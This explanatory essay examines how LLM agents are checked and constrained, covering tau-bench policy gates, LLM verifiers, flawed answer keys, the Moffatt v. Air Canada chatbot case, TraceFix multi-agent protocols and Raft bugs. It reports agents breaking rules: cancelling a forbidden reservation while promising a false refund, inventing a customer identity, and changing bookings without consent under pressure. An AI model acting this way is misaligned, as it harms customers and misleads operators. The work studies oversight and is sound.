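In the first airline task, a customer wants to cancel reservation EHGLP3. The ticket is basic economy, the customer bought it more than 24 hours ago, and it has no travel insurance. The policy forbids cancellation in this case, so the agent should refuse and leave the database alone. OpenRouter published a run in which GPT-4o mini did the following:

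| Event | What the software checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up EHGLP3 | The reservation exists | The fare, booking time and lack of insurance appear |
| Agent cancels EHGLP3 | The reservation exists | Its status changes to "cancelled" |
| Agent promises a $208 refund | Nothing | The customer receives a false promise |
| Grader compares the databases | They match the reference | They differ, so the score is 0 |

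Both tool calls are well formed. Each names a real tool and gives a real reservation number in the right format. The first call returned all the facts the agent needed. But the cancellation tool does not contain the cancellation policy, so it did not return an error.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the benchmark's policy document contains two warnings about this gap. A protocol-level proof would not close it either, unless somebody wrote the cancellation rules into the formal model. Testing the agent once is also unreliable, since GPT-4o mini cited the 24-hour rule and refused in another run of the same task.

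### Silent wrong states and the gates that prevent some of them

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call the result a silent wrong state, in which the database ends up wrong although no tool reported an error. Silent wrong states made up 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks. This figure includes failures other than policy violations, because an agent that books the wrong flight or refuses a permitted change also leaves the database wrong without causing an error. An operator who watches only for error messages will miss all of these failures.

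Their remedy was four policy gates. These gates read the current records as well as the call, while Amazon's gateway receives only the call. For reservation EHGLP3, the cancellation gate would read the fare, booking time and insurance status, then reject the call and give the agent a reason.

With the gates in place, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repetition with 750 new runs showed almost the same increase, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Consistency improved even more, with the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%. The gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something.

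Some of the gain probably comes from how the benchmark rewards inaction. When the correct response is to refuse, a gate that blocks the cancellation leaves the database in the same state as the reference solution. The agent can then pass even if it gives the customer a poor explanation or none. The airline still benefits by avoiding a forbidden cancellation, but the gain overstates how much better the agent handled the conversation.

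The gates were especially effective against deception. In one task, the customer lies about when they booked to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, the gated agents solved it in all 16 attempts, while no ungated setup solved it more than once in 16. The gate can check the booking time in the database, so it doesn't rely on the customer's account.

The four gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the reference solution and counted the block as correct if the reference solution also avoided that call:

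| Gate | What it blocks | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations ruled out by fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken | 161 | 161 |
| Read first | Changes to a record the agent has not read | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | Wrong prices for bags, or forbidden removal of bags | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Any change in the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42 because its rule was badly translated and ordinary code applied it without fail. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement to the cancellation gate, but their evidence is mixed. They also removed one gate at a time from a set of five. The score fell by only 2 points without the cancellation gate and rose by 3 to 6 points without any one of the others, so those other gates may have done slightly more harm than good on these tasks.

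GPT-4o mini still failed 145 of its 250 runs with gates, compared with 176 without them. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and never found a permitted alternative, so it failed all five times. The system also lets a call through if a gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues chose this to avoid accidentally blocking legitimate requests, but it means that the guarantee holds only while the gate works. A company that cares more about wrongful refunds than about delays could have the system block the call instead.

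Gates also add little where the tools already enforce the rules. On eight retail tasks, successes fell from 40 out of 64 to 37 with the gates. The difference could be chance, and a bug in the gates had blocked some corrected requests that the tools would have accepted. Even the airline tools enforce some rules. OpenRouter shows a small Llama model trying to remove a passenger from a booking. The tool rejected the call because the number of passengers did not match, and the model repeated the identical call four more times. This is also a failure, but it leaves visible errors.

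GPT-5.2, a newer model, still attempted at least one blocked call in 43 of 250 gated runs. Its success rate was 71.6% with gates and 61.2% without. That 10.4-point gain is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 20.8 points, and three tasks got worse after a gate intervened. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the gates from the same policy and tested them on the same tasks, without holding any back.

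*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* supports the main result with a separate test of the same idea. An ungated Qwen3-235B agent made wrongful changes in 54 of 100 airline conversations. In 35 it only made extra changes, in 9 it used the right tools with wrong details, and in 10 it did both. After adding a gate, the researchers replayed 100 new conversations through its rules and found no forbidden change that had gone through. The replay shows the agent did not get around the gate, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the rules because it used the same rules. A better test of the rules was to run the 49 database changes from the reference solutions through the gate, which blocked none of them.

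*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) supports placing such checks just before a write. It analysed where agents departed from a successful course of action. Each additional departure in a step that changed the database reduced the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks, while departures in other steps had little or no effect. This is partly because success is graded by the final database, but a mistaken lookup is also harmless to an airline if nobody acts on it.

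### The verifier tax

The gates above are ordinary code. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested using a language model as the checker instead. They ran 2,970 conversations on τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three setups. In the first, the agent's tool calls ran immediately. In the second, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that could reject a call and explain why. In the third, the verifier also received the policy's safety rules. After a rejection, the agent could try again, up to three attempts in total. The system then accepted the last proposal even if the verifier had rejected it.

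Sah and colleagues judged conduct separately from the benchmark's score, using a program to audit every conversation for three kinds of violation: acting before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit consent, and inventing information such as a customer number. They counted a success as safe only if the final database was correct and the audit found no violation.

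| Model and tasks | Verifier with safety rules | All successes | Safe successes | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | No | 22.7% | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | Yes | 23.3% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | No | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | Yes | 21.5% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | No | 28.7% | 0.7% | 28.0% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | Yes | 25.3% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
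| GLM-4-9B, retail | No | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | Yes | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The highest safe success rate in the study was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with a verifier that did not have the safety rules. Yet Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals in one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks.

These two results are compatible partly because a single violation makes the whole conversation unsafe, so a verifier that catches most violations may save few conversations. The most common violation was also hard for the verifier to detect. In one retail conversation without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so GPT-OSS-20B looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. According to Sah and colleagues, the tool accepted these invented details and the run earned full marks. A verifier that reads only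 the proposed call and the conversation has trouble telling whether a plausible customer number came from the database or the model made it up.

The 94.1% figure is a doubtful measure of all violations. Sah and colleagues define it as a share of non-compliant proposals but elsewhere describe it as a share of conversations. Their audit also found invented information in 93.7% of this model's retail conversations, so the verifier and the audit probably measured different things.

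Poor recovery after rejections is another possible explanation, but most of the apparent failure to recover reflects how rarely these models succeeded at all. The success rate across both verifier setups was 21.3% in conversations with no rejections or tool errors and 18.7% in those with rejections only. With the safety rules in place, GPT-OSS-20B went on to succeed in about 21% of airline conversations where the verifier had intervened on policy grounds, and GLM-4-9B in about 6% of retail ones. The paper's most extreme result, near-zero recovery from safety rejections in retail, rests on only three cases for GPT-OSS-20B.

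The setups with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Part of this increase came from the planner rather than from verification.

Dantas and colleagues take the verifier tax as evidence that an agent blocked from one unsafe action will look for another route to the same goal. They recommend rules that cover the agent's whole plan. They note that nobody has replicated the finding independently, and they rate its certainty "Very Low". The logs give only limited support to the idea that agents look for another route. In the 28 conversations that reached the retry limit, the verifier returned the same reason for all three rejections, so the agent appears to have been stuck.

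Sah and colleagues propose replacing part of the language-model verifier with code that rejects any identifier that has not appeared earlier in the session, but they did not test this. Such a check would probably have stopped the "John Doe" lookup. It is similar in kind to Reddy and colleagues' rule that an agent must read a record before changing it.

### How current models do

Newer models complete far more of the tasks. On November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's airline leaderboard with 80.0%, and the top 27 entries all scored between 76% and 80%. Sierra reports about 85% for text agents that reason before they answer. These scores are not directly comparable with those of the two small models because the task versions and simulated customers differ.

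Higher scores also do not show how many of the successes were safe, because the leaderboard does not check conversations for unverified identities or missing consent. Scores can fall sharply on a new kind of task. In March 2026 Sierra added banking tasks in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, completed about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% even when it was given exactly the right documents.

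Capable models can also follow every airline rule and still get the customer's request wrong. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists errors on the airline tasks that could have cost real customers money. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. In another conversation, it booked every flight in business class although the customer had asked to keep the return flights in economy. GPT-5 also completed a purchase with the wrong payment method. A gate that encodes the airline's policy would not block an over-budget booking, because the budget appears only in the customer's messages.

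### When the answer key breaks the policy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench partly because its explicit rules, such as refund policies and change fees, let researchers measure whether agents obey them. This measurement works only if the reference solutions obey the rules too. Princeton's *Benchmark*, part of a project that tracks agent reliability, reports faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

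Some faults are clerical, such as wrong passenger details. Other tasks are ambiguous, or ask for changes that are impossible because the date has passed. The most serious faults are reference solutions that contradict the policy, for example by cancelling a flight when the policy forbids it. An agent then scores 0 for correctly refusing and 1 for breaking the policy, so a correct policy gate would lower the score on such a task.

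The best agent in Princeton's tests scored 58.8% on the full set of 50 tasks, while the best score on the 26 tasks without known faults was 83.1%. A company that read only the first number could conclude that agents were much worse at following policy than they are. The faults also affect earlier research by Sah and colleagues, whose success rates depend on the original benchmark's answer keys. Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set. Cuadron and colleagues have released another corrected version, and Sierra has since fixed many incorrect expected actions with help from Amazon, Anthropic and others.

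Even with correct answer keys, the grading would have gaps. OpenRouter points out that an agent that reports savings of "$23,552.50" fails if the expected text is "23553", because the program looks for exact text. In a task where the right response is to refuse, an agent that ignores the customer completely gets full marks as long as it changes nothing. The task for EHGLP3 includes a written expectation that the agent should refuse, but OpenRouter's grading doesn't check it.

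The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found such errors in 40% of the retail conversations they examined, including critical errors in 12%. In their telephone-support conversations, which constrain the customer more tightly, the rates were 16% and 6%. An agent may therefore fail because the customer left early or asked for something not in the script.

A τ-bench score measures how often an agent's final database and required messages agree with an answer key, given a customer who may not follow the script. The score is useful but indirect evidence of semantic correctness. The answer key is a kind of specification, and it can be wrong in the same ways as a formula or an invariant. Anyone who claims to have measured whether an agent's decisions are right should say who checked the key and which parts of each decision the grader examines.

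τ-bench also mostly avoids conditions that require someone's judgment, because its database stores the relevant facts, such as the booking time of reservation EHGLP3. A test based on the broken kettle would have to treat one person's judgment as the truth.

### A wrong answer with no tool call: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

An agent can cause a dispute about a refund without changing any record. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not give this discount after travel.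 Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and applied for the difference, which Air Canada refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision does not establish whether it used a language model.

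A policy gate in front of the refund tool would not have prevented the error, because the chatbot answered without making a tool call for the gate to inspect. τ-bench's database comparison would have missed it too. A check like Amazon's, which compares the answer with the written policy, could have caught it, because the airline had published a rule covering this case.

Once Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer, enforcing the policy was no longer enough. A gate with a perfect copy of Air Canada's bereavement policy would have rejected Moffatt's refund request, just as the airline's staff did. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay because of what the chatbot had told Moffatt, which the policy did not cover.

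## Language-model agents following a checked protocol: TraceFix

Each agent in τ-bench serves one customer on its own. Agents that share a job can also block one another, even if every individual decision is sensible. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Rutgers University that designs a protocol for a team of agents, checks the design with TLC and then has language models carry it out. The experiments show how much protection the team loses when the agents receive the checked design as instructions in a prompt.

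### From a task description to a team of agents

TraceFix starts with a plain-language description of a task, such as writing a survey paper. Claude Opus 4.6 turns this into a topology, which lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels between them. Most of the resources are locks, which only one agent can hold at a time. Each channel carries messages in one direction and allows only certain message labels, such as `submit` or `revise`. Ordinary code rejects a topology with an obvious mistake, such as a channel to an agent that doesn't exist.

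Opus then writes a PlusCal process for each agent, with steps for sending and receiving messages and for taking and releasing locks. The process contains a nondeterministic choice wherever the agent must use judgment. For example, a reviewer may accept a section or ask for changes, and TLC explores both possibilities.

TLC searches mainly for four kinds of error:

- Two agents hold the same lock.
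- The team reaches a deadlock, in which no agent can take another step although some have not finished.
- An agent finishes without releasing a lock.
- All the agents finish but leave messages unread.

When TLC finds an error, Opus receives the counterexample and edits the PlusCal code without changing the topology. This repeats until TLC finds no errors. TraceFix then copies each process word for word into the prompt of the agent that will carry it out, along with a list of the locks and channels that agent may use. While the agents work, a runtime monitor rejects any use of a lock or channel that the topology does not allow.

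### A survey paper that never gets finished

One of the hardest tasks is a survey paper written by seven agents: four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. They have 17 channels and six locks, with one lock for each researcher's section, one for the figures and one for the database.

In the first design, the data analyst answered one request from each researcher and then stopped. TLC found a 97-step counterexample in which the reviewer asks researcher D for a revision. D requests new data, but the analyst has already stopped. D waits for the figures, the reviewer waits for D's new draft, and the editor waits for the reviewer's approval, so nobody can continue. A test in which the reviewer accepted every section immediately would not have revealed the deadlock.

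In simplified form, the repair to the data analyst was:

```
before:
  repeat 4 times:
    receive a data request, send the figures
  stop

after:
  repeat until all 4 researchers have said they are done:
    receive a message from any researcher
    if it is a data request, send the figures
  stop
```

The reviewer had a similar fault, because it counted approvals and could stop too early. After Opus fixed this, TLC searched 7.7 million states in 45 seconds and found no violation.

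### Forty-eight designs that passed

Xia and colleagues ran the design stage on 48 tasks from 16 settings, including software development, drug discovery and chip manufacturing. All 48 designs eventually passed, 30 (62.5%) at the first attempt and the rest after at most four repairs. Designs for 14 of the 16 easy tasks passed at the first attempt, compared with 4 of the 16 hard ones. A design took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average.

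Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 addressed deadlocks, five followed a search that ran out of time, three fixed syntax errors and one dealt with unread messages. All nine tasks that used only locks passed on the first attempt. One of these was a textbook problem in which seven philosophers share seven forks and each needs two to eat. Opus found the standard solution without help, which is for everyone to pick up forks in a fixed order. The mistakes arose where messages were combined with retries, revisions or other branches. In seven cases, for instance, an agent waited for one particular message when a different one might arrive.

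The 100% pass rate does not show that the designs do their jobs. TraceFix keeps repairing a design until it passes, and its four checks are the same for every task. A team whose agents all stopped immediately would pass, like the refund workflow with its payment step deleted. Running the designs gives better evidence.

### Four ways to run a team

Each task has a simulation with its own tools and objectives, such as a successful build or a completed review. Xia and colleagues compared four setups in 3,456 runs with two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Some runs included one or two deliberate tool failures.

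With the topology monitor, agents received the checked protocol in their prompts, and the monitor rejected forbidden operations. The prompt-only setup had the same tools and protocol-based prompts but did not check operations against the topology. In the mediator setup, a program handled all locks and messages for the agents, so the agents could not break the coordination rules. The chat-only agents organized themselves in a shared chat room, without locks or channels.

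These are the results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per setup. The last column includes livelock, in which agents stay busy without making progress.

| Setup | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompt only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
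| Chat only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

Chat was a poor substitute for locks. In that setup, 61.2% of tool calls failed because another agent was already using the resource.

With the weaker GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitor and mediator setups and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol with preventing about half of the loss. However, the prompt-only agents also had protocol-based prompts, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of enforcing a protocol than for the value of verifying it.

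To isolate the effect of verification, Xia and colleagues ran a separate paired test. For each of 15 tasks, they ran one protocol that had passed TLC and one that had failed, both with the topology monitor. Verification cut the share of runs with deadlock or livelock from 31.1% (42 of 135) to 14.1% (19 of 135), and the average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The benefit was greatest in runs with tool failures, probably because failures lead agents into retries and other rare branches, where design errors tend to go unnoticed.

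A counterexample shows that a failure is possible but not how likely it is. In one software task, the protocol that failed the check had a possible deadlock: a developer could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and the agent that runs tests could hold the build server while waiting for the repository. None of the nine runs with this protocol deadlocked. But when two tools failed, the agents using it met 70.8% of their objectives, compared with 100% for those using the repaired version.

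Some companies can avoid the problem by using one agent, which has no other agent to wait for. A single GPT-5 mini agent that worked through the tasks in sequence cost about $0.10 per run, compared with $0.19 for a monitored team, but took about 304 seconds instead of 93. A single agent won't suit every task, but it is worth considering before designing a protocol.

### Why a deadlock-free design still deadlocks

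TLC checks the complete order of steps, but the monitor checks each operation separately. In the survey task, the monitor lets researcher A message the data analyst and the reviewer, and take the locks for section A and the database, in any order. If the data analyst ignores its prompt and stops after four requests, the team can reach the same deadlock that the repair removed. The monitor can't prevent this, because stopping early doesn't use a forbidden lock or channel.

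The order of steps therefore depends on how well each language model follows its prompt. The models don't seem to do this reliably. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations in the 432 runs with GPT-5 mini, or about three per run, and 2,350 with GPT-5 nano. These counts include only the departures from the protocol that the monitor could detect.

Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% of deadlocks and livelocks to agents taking steps out of order. That probably explains many of them, but TLC did not check for livelock, so a team could have entered one while following the design exactly. The mediator runs also got stuck 4.5% of the time, even though those agents could not break the coordination rules.

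Models have trouble with the order of steps in simpler settings too. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave seven models written procedures that used simple arithmetic tools. Every model did worst on the overall order of calls, passing 11% to 69% of those checks, compared with 86% to 98% of the checks on how many calls to make. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the order checks. Some of these failures came from making calls in parallel that should have been sequential. This is harmless in simple arithmetic, but it could cause harm in a workflow where one agent has to finish before another starts.

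Long procedures are even harder to follow. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on written arithmetic procedures without tools. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Several of the models were small, and an agent with tools could run such a procedure as code, so the figures mainly show that errors accumulate with length.

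Even when a model gives the steps in the right order, the software that runs them may carry them out in the wrong one. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, tested LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. Its standard tool runner starts all the calls in one message at the same time. Khan asked GPT-4o mini to set up a database in five steps, and in all 30 runs it put several calls in one message. In 22 of those runs, the steps took effect in the wrong order, and in some the system sent live traffic to a database that did not yet exist. The conversation record still listed the results in the right order, so a developer reading it would not have noticed the error. Running the calls one at a time removed the problem. Khan simulated the delays, so 22 out of 30 is not a real-world rate.

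Developers can enforce the order of steps outside the prompt. Xia and colleagues suggest keeping a program counter that records each agent's current position in the protocol, so that the monitor can reject steps taken too early.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) does something similar for a single agent by offering it only the tools that the protocol allows at that point. Sikaroudi tested this on the τ-bench airline tasks, where the agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. When asked to confirm, the simulated customers first pushed back with replies such as "just do it and stop asking". With GPT-4.1, a standard agent went ahead and changed bookings without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it did so in 29 of 128 runs. When customers cooperated, Haiku followed the rule every time.

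The Concordat agent could not see the tools that change bookings until the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". It completed about as many tasks as the standard agent. Its score of zero unconfirmed changes was guaranteed, because the same keyword test controlled the tools and counted the violations. The test would also accept "yes, but not that one". Concordat enforces the order of steps well, but recognizing consent still requires understanding what the customer means.

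A more thorough approach lets ordinary programs control the whole workflow. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language in which a developer describes all the exchanges between agents in a single specification. Software then derives a separate program for each agent, and the method guarantees that these programs cannot deadlock. The language models supply content and decisions within these programs. The guarantee does not yet cover a model call that never returns, which would leave other agents waiting.

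### Why the mediator finished less work

The mediator had about half as many deadlocks and livelocks as the topology monitor, but only 44.7% of its runs met every objective, compared with 81.5% for the monitor. Xia and colleagues explain that when a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator allowed no way to adapt. A monitored agent could try something else as long as it used allowed locks and channels. Runs with the mediator often completed most objectives and then stalled on the last few.

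Tool failures may not be the whole explanation, because the four setups ranked the same in runs without deliberate failures. With GPT-5 nano, however, the mediator overtook the prompt-only setup. Strict control therefore seems to help more when the model is weak, although Xia and colleagues did not test a large model in these roles.

Elkoussy and Perez found a similar trade-off when they compared two ways of enforcing their procedures. One blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it. The other ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models, but three models had their lowest scores when violations could end the run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 out of 1 without enforcement, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 when runs could be cut short.

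Elkoussy and Perez also point out that stopping a workflow halfway can cause harm. For example, a shop might cancel an order and never send the refund. A strict mediator would probably do better if the design included permitted steps for likely tool failures, such as a retry, an undo or a request for human help. TLC could then check those branches too.

### Models simplified until they pass

TLC checks how the agents in the survey task coordinate but not the content of the survey, so the reviewer may still approve a section full of invented references. Xia and colleagues state this limit and claim only that the coordination is correct.

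TraceFix also leaves out liveness, so passing the check does not mean that the team will finish. It does so because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft, and a requirement to finish would rule out valid protocols. A weaker requirement, that finishing always remains possible, would allow repeated rejections but exclude a loop with no way out. Sikaroudi checks this weaker requirement for each single-agent protocol in Concordat.

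TraceFix also bounds its search. By default, it allows three waiting messages per channel and treats a longer queue as a violation. Xia and colleagues reran five of the hard tasks with queue limits of three, five and seven messages and a five-minute timeout. Four passed at every queue limit. The fifth, a manufacturing task with seven agents, timed out at all three, although the main results list it as verified in under a minute. Xia and colleagues explain that some hard tasks need a lower queue limit or simpler retries for the search to finish. The original pass for this task therefore probably covers a narrower model.

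Simplifying a model to make it pass can remove the behaviour that most needed checking. In the survey task, Opus could have removed the deadlock by deleting the reviewer's option to request a revision. The new model would have passed, but the real reviewer would still request revisions. Xia and colleagues call this kind of mismatch semantic drift. When a search ran out of time, some repairs simplified the retries in the model but not in the simulation, so the agents could do things that TLC had not checked.

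The paired test suggests that this weakens the benefit of verification. The gains were clear on tasks where the original fault was a deadlock. Among the tasks where the search had run out of time, one showed no difference between the passed and failed protocols, and another showed only a moderate difference. Anyone relying on a pass should first check the final model against the task description for missing branches. The counterexamples help because a repaired model should still allow the events that led up to the deadlock, such as the request for a revision.

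### Stale information and deterministic generation

A language model can take many seconds to decide what to do, and the information it has read may change in the meantime. Khan gives the example of a travel agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and starts preparing a booking. The user changes the date to 21 June, but the agent still books the 14th. Khan calls this stale generation. It is the same kind of race as in the refund workflow, but with a much longer gap between reading and acting.

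Khan modeled this and three related faults in TLA+, and TLC found an example of each in models with at most two agents. Khan then used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, to prove that certain programs detect or prevent them. A system can prevent stale generation by locking the information while the agent works, or by checking for changes before saving the result and starting again if it finds any.

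Khan assumes for these results that generation is deterministic, meaning that an agent that has read the same information and can see the same tools always produces the same output. Real models usually choose at random among several likely words, so they can respond differently to identical inputs. Setting a model to always choose the most likely word does not remove all of this variation.

The proofs do not depend on the agent being deterministic. They allow it to write any value, much as the refund model allows it to approve or deny any request. Khan needs determinism only to show that using old information changed the agent's decision. An engineer could rerun a deterministic agent's decision with the new information and attribute any difference to the change, but a real model's decision might differ by chance.

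Khan therefore measured how often new information changed an agent's decision, which depended heavily on the agent's role. A reviewer that had looked at a document before another agent filled it in changed its verdict in all 43 cases. An engineer resolving support tickets changed its decision in 18 of 33 cases, and an editor writing its own text did so in none of 100. Stale generation may also be rare in existing systems. Khan's detector found no cases in 600 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, few of which had agents sharing information in a way that could cause it.

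Replaying recorded outputs can make a workflow deterministic even when the model is not. Khan points to durable-execution engines such as Temporal, which log a workflow's history so that it can resume after a crash. Suppose a support agent approves a refund and the server fails before the payment. If the restarted workflow called the model again, the model might deny the same request. With replay, the engine returns the recorded approval and the workflow continues to the payment.

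This makes one run repeatable, but another customer with an identical request may still get a different answer. Replay also preserves mistakes, so if the agent believed a false story about a broken kettle, the recorded approval stands. The approval may also be out of date by the time the server restarts, because the dispute process could have paid the customer during the outage. The workflow still has to run `check_and_pay` against the current record before it sends money.

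## A proved design with faulty implementations: Raft

The repaired refund workflow relies on its database to check and pay in a single step and to keep the record afterwards. Many databases store copies of every record on several servers so the data survives if one fails. The servers have to agree on the order of changes, or one copy could show a refund that another lacks. Raft is a widely used protocol for reaching this agreement. Its design has unusually strong proofs, but in 2026 a testing company reported bugs in every implementation it had tried.

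### How Raft keeps copies in agreement

Servers that start in the same state and apply the same commands in the same order stay identical. Raft supplies the order. It divides time into numbered terms, and a server becomes the leader for a term if a majority vote for it. The others are followers. Clients send their commands to the leader, which adds each one to a numbered log and sends it to the followers. Once a majority of the servers have stored an entry, the leader commits it by applying the command and telling the followers to do the same. The leader also sends regular heartbeats, messages without a new entry that show it is still running. A follower that receives none for a while starts an election in a new term.

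Raft's safety depends on overlapping majorities. In a university lecture, Blanton (2026) argues by contradiction that, among three servers, two conflicting decisions would need a server that agreed to both, because any two majorities share at least one server. This works as long as no server forgets what it has agreed to and no more than half the servers fail.

Lim, Primi and Padhye (2026), in an article on finding bugs in Raft implementations, explain that Raft has a written proof, a model check and a machine-checked proof. They know of only two other public protocols of this kind with a machine-checked proof, Paxos and MultiPaxos. The central result, that no two servers ever apply different commands at the same position in the log, applies to the design. Some teams have also proved code correct, but most Raft implementations are ordinary programs written from the published description.

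### A simple test that found bugs everywhere

Lim, Primi and Padhye work for Antithesis, which sells a platform that runs software in a simulated environment, injects faults and can reproduce any failure it finds. They ran clusters of three servers with a workload called Chain of Blocks. A client sends commands made of random bytes, and each server keeps a count of the commands it has applied and a hash, a short fingerprint of their contents. According to Antithesis, any difference between the servers' copies must come from a different sequence of commands or from an error in applying them. Because this state machine is so simple, a different sequence is the likely cause.

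In one published log, all three servers had the same hash after 243 commands. One server then applied a different 244th command from the other two. Disrupting the network was enough to cause such failures, without crashing a server or corrupting a disk. The implementations with bugs included HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft.

Antithesis profits if people conclude they need more testing. However, it describes the HashiCorp bugs in enough detail for others to check its account against the code, so readers don't have to take its word that those bugs exist. It has not yet published such detail to support its claim about the other implementations. The tests also don't show how often the bugs cause trouble in practice, because the platform deliberately creates network conditions that are rare in a real data centre.

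Other testers have found serious bugs in Raft implementations. Kingsbury (2020), in *Redis-Raft 1b3fbf6*, reported 21 issues in development builds of a Raft extension for the Redis database, including lost updates and total data loss whenever a new leader took over. Redis Labs, which paid for the tests, appeared to have fixed all but one of them by the time of the report. The etcd project, whose data store uses Raft, now runs its own tests on Antithesis's platform. It says that with its earlier approach, finding a bug depended on chance and reproducing it was hard.

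### The heartbeat race

HashiCorp Raft is the basis of Consul, Nomad and Vault, which many companies use to run their infrastructure. Its main thread handles most messages one at a time, as Raft's design assumes. Heartbeats are handled faster, by the same thread that receives them from the network. Padhye presumes this is meant to prevent needless elections when the main thread is busy. The library's documentation on pkg.go.dev warns that very large log entries can delay heartbeats.

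The trouble is that a heartbeat may also announce a new term. The network thread then changes the server's term and role while the main thread may be using them. Here is how that makes the copies differ, with servers A, B and C and with terms 7 and 8 as examples:

| Step | Event | A's term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The link between A and B fails. A stands for election in term 7, and C votes for A, but the vote is slow to arrive | 7 |
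| 2 | B stands for election in term 8 and wins with C's vote | 7 |
| 3 | C's old vote reaches A, which becomes leader for term 7 | 7 |
| 4 | B sends A a heartbeat for term 8, which is delayed | 7 |
| 5 | A client sends command X to A. A's main thread still considers A the leader and starts to prepare a log entry | 7 |
| 6 | The heartbeat arrives. A's network thread sets the term to 8 and makes A a follower | 8 |
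| 7 | A's main thread labels X with the current term, 8, and sends it to the other servers | 8 |
| 8 | B, the real leader for term 8, sends out command Y for the same position in the log | 8 |

The two leaders at step 3 are harmless because they belong to different terms, and a server that has reached term 8 rejects entries from a leader of term 7. The damage occurs at step 7. Since each term has only one leader, Raft treats two entries with the same position and term as identical. X and Y now have the same position and term, so some servers may commit X and others Y without detecting the conflict. If X records a refund, some copies of the database will not contain it, and a `check_and_pay` that reads one of those copies will pay again.

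The bug has the same form as the original refund race. If A's main thread had handled the heartbeat, the result would have been safe in either order. Either A would have finished labelling X with term 7 first, and servers in term 8 would have rejected it, or A would have become a follower first and turned the client away.

The same shortcut can let a server vote twice. Suppose a server in term 284 receives a heartbeat for term 285 and a vote request for term 286 at almost the same moment. The network thread sees that 285 is newer than 284. Before it records the new term, the main thread moves to term 286 and casts a vote. The network thread then sets the term back to 285. When the server next reaches term 286, it has no record of its vote and can vote for a different server. In one of Antithesis's logs, node 2 votes for both other servers in term 286, and each of them announces that it has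 won the election.

Between them, the two versions of the race can violate four of the five safety properties in the Raft paper.

### A snapshot rule and a stuck flag

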